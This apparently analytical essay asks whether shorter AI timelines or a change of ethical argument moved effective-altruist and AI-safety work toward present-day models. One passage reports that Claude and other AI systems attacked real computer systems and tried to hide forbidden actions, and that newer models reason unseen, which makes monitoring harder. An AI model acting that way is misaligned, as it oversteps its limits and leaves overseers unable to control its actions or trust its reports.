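| **Future generations count** | Agent foundations; training students as researchers; refuges; making the long-run future better | Aligning and monitoring today's models; a pause of many years if it helps; preventing permanent tyranny; early rules for digital minds and space |
| **Only people alive now count** | Global health; pandemic defence; preventing nuclear war; a little AI safety theory | Aligning and monitoring today's models; a shorter pause; defence against AI misuse; pandemic defence; preventing nuclear war |

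A longtermist who comes to expect an AI catastrophe in three years instead of 30 has good reason, without any change in ethics, to leave agent foundations and student training, because neither is likely to pay off in time. Monitoring today's models becomes urgent. Someone who counts only present lives has an even stronger reason to switch, since a disaster in three years would take far more years of life from people alive today than one in 30. Work on AI risk may now be a better use of the money they used to give to pandemic defence.

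A change of ethics makes less difference when people expect advanced AI soon. Someone who expects it in three years and stops counting future generations would still fund alignment and monitoring, but would lose interest in rules for settling space and accept a shorter pause in AI development. If they expected it in 30 years, the same change of ethics would change nearly everything they support. The share of the change due to the argument therefore depends on the forecast.

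Nuclear war is a useful test because the argument and faster AI have opposite effects on its priority. Leaving out the far future makes nuclear war much more important relative to AI, while a forecast of dangerous AI within three years makes AI the more pressing of the two. Nuclear work has not clearly revived since 2022, which is weak evidence that the forecast mattered more than the argument.

### How far did the forecasts move?

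METR tracks AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) noted that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

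This surprised professional AI forecasters. When the best model METR had measured could complete tasks about five hours long, Ajeya Cotra predicted that this limit would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. A model released two and a half months after the five-hour model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra titled her follow-up *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

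The big revision came in November, after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

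All of the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for faster AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

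The time horizons have also drawn criticism. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. A steady trend on well-defined test tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how AI performs in real research.

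These criticisms affect whether people were right to change their plans. They matter less than the dates do for explaining why plans changed, since an organization acts on the forecast it believes. The 2026 revisions came three years after Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can changed their labels, so they cannot have caused that change. Only the earlier fall in Cotra's median came soon enough to be a possible cause.

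### Changing the work without changing the ethics

80,000 Hours decided to focus more on AGI (artificial general intelligence) after the renamings but before the latest forecasts. On March 20, 2025, Bowerman (2025) told effective altruists in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the charity would put its proactive effort into AGI while keeping its older material online. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons: companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, the risks are significant, and people had done fairly little to reduce them.

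None of those reasons involves a new view about whose interests matter. Binksmith, who works at 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organization's definition of impact includes non-human sentient beings and that it had no plans to change this. A longtermist charity could reach the same decision just by moving from the left side of the table to the right.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction for more immediate reasons. The team had long tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

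Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could find out why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This makes it harder to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but tools that translate its internal activity into text were already useful enough that Anthropic had built monitors on them.

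Lindsey's reasons only partly concern timelines, and none concern future generations. Faster AI changed the team's work mainly by creating problems that the company already had to deal with. A researcher who expected superintelligence in 2040 could have made the same choice. Even if AI had advanced more slowly, the team might have moved away from its older programme because it was proving so hard.

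Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that have to be solved for AGI to go well, with experiments to measure progress. Nanda had not really identified as a longtermist even in 2022, so giving up longtermism cannot be why he moved to quicker work. His colleagues may have had different views, so this is weaker evidence about the team as a whole.

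By their own accounts, Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can relabelled their work in 2023 without changing much of it. One participant in the discussion of *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* doubted that there had been much of a shift. The participant said that a group of effective altruist charities still seemed to favour longtermist projects, and that a global health fund had closed while the Long-Term Future Fund survived.

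These cases suggest that faster AI has changed people's daily work more than the new argument has. But they cover only a handful of organizations, and the evidence is mostly the organizations' own explanations. The argument may also take longer to have an effect, since someone who joined the field in 2023 because they feared AI might kill their family may not be choosing grants until 2030.

### What the funding totals can show

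Grant records would be better evidence than explanations of why priorities changed. One could total each funder's AI safety spending by year, before and after 2023, and separate spending on research into today's models from spending on refuges and slow theoretical work. The totals that AlgorithmWatch and Transformer give for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, can't be used for this comparison because neither is broken down by year.

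Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, allow a rough comparison. *AI Futures Project*, an online profile of that forecasting group, reports that the fund granted $141 million since 2019 and $34.33 million in 2025, with 86% of the 2025 money going to AI safety. If the larger figure includes 2025, the fund's grants to all causes averaged about $18 million a year from 2019 to 2024. In 2025 it gave nearly $30 million to AI safety alone.

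The fund has kept both "survival" and "flourishing" in its name, so a change of label does not explain the increase. Shorter timelines might explain it, but so might growth in Tallinn's fortune or more good applicants. The figures are second-hand and do not show how much went to AI safety in each earlier year. They do show that a funder can greatly increase its grants without renaming itself, but not what effect the renamings had elsewhere.

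Published research is no easier to interpret. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords to classify 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as both. Keywords don't show why a researcher chose a topic. Someone who wants to protect people in the year 3000 could write the same paper on monitoring, with the same keywords, as someone who is afraid of dying in 2027.

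### FTX, ChatGPT, governments and company jobs

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so a simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate their effects. The collapse embarrassed the movement and also ended the FTX Future Fund. Projects that depended on the fund lost money because their donor was bankrupt, regardless of anyone's views about future generations.

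ChatGPT gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI system. It may have made the danger easier to imagine and brought in recruits who had never heard the longtermist argument. Advocates could then have chosen the plainer, near-term argument because it suited this new audience. In that case ChatGPT would have caused both the field's growth and part of the change in argument. It cannot explain the start of that change, because the first proposals came earlier in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

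Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, weeks after Open Philanthropy advertised jobs under its division's new name. Ministers answer to present-day voters, so they had reason to fund tests of whether AI could help with weapons and hacking, even if advocates had kept talking about the far future. Advocates who wanted ministers' support also had reason to stop talking about it. Government funding may therefore have encouraged the new argument as well as resulted from it.

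Company hiring also moves researchers towards today's models. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of the ideas his team was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The foundation was already studying short timelines while it still used the longtermist label. In November 2025, Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. People who take jobs like this work on current models because the company builds them, and may not have changed their ethics or their forecast.

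### Sharing a forecast but not an ethics

The closest to a fair comparison is between groups that all expect AI soon but differ in how seriously they take the far future. 80,000 Hours still takes it seriously. The site menu on its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a page updated in September 2026, lists loss of control among its core problems. It also lists space governance, the moral status of digital minds and "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale) among its emerging priorities. Forethought also expects very advanced AI and works on improving the long-run future.

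A member of the Effective Institutions Project, replying to Barnes, reported that in the project's rough calculations, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when counting only the next ten years. The calculations left out animal welfare and assumed a donor willing to accept very uncertain estimates. Even so, someone who looks only ten years ahead has a reason to work on AI and almost none to work on space governance.

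This contrast fits the table. The forecast explains the attention to AI, and concern for the far future explains the extra subjects on the 80,000 Hours list. But the organizations also differ in their funders, staff and purpose, and a website menu does not show how much time anyone spends on each subject. Organizations that share a forecast can also choose different priorities. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which belongs to the same movement and follows the same news, chose to keep promoting the movement's general principles when 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI.

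At the shortest timelines, the ethical disagreement has little effect on what to do next. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026), who also contributed to METR's November report, thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 if nobody intervenes. Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to pause or slow down sharply within 6 to 12 months, or lobbying California to make them, and considers lobbying in Washington promising only if an incident occurs that is about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Jurkovic also recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure progress and collect evidence of risk, while some people keep working on alignment in case superintelligence comes anyway. A longtermist and someone who counts only present lives could both accept these recommendations, although they might later disagree about how long a pause should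 last.

Jurkovic believes most non-technical people in AI safety are not doing work that could produce results so soon. If so, the field has changed its priorities less than its most alarmed members think it should. Mowshowitz would not want everyone to switch to faster work, because a plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is also a bad plan. People who are unsure about the date have a reason to continue some slower projects.

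No study has isolated the effect of the argument. Researchers could give grantmakers the same forecast, show half the longtermist case and half the catastrophe-centred case, and ask each group to divide a budget between projects. Other grantmakers could see the same argument with different forecasts. This would measure immediate choices but miss any slower effect through recruitment.

A reader of the 80,000 Hours announcement, untanglerfish, suggested that the charity promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. The commitment would also test why the charity had changed direction. An organization that changed only because of its forecast should be willing to go back, while one that had stopped caring about the far future would have less reason to restore its old longtermist projects, even if AI slowed down.
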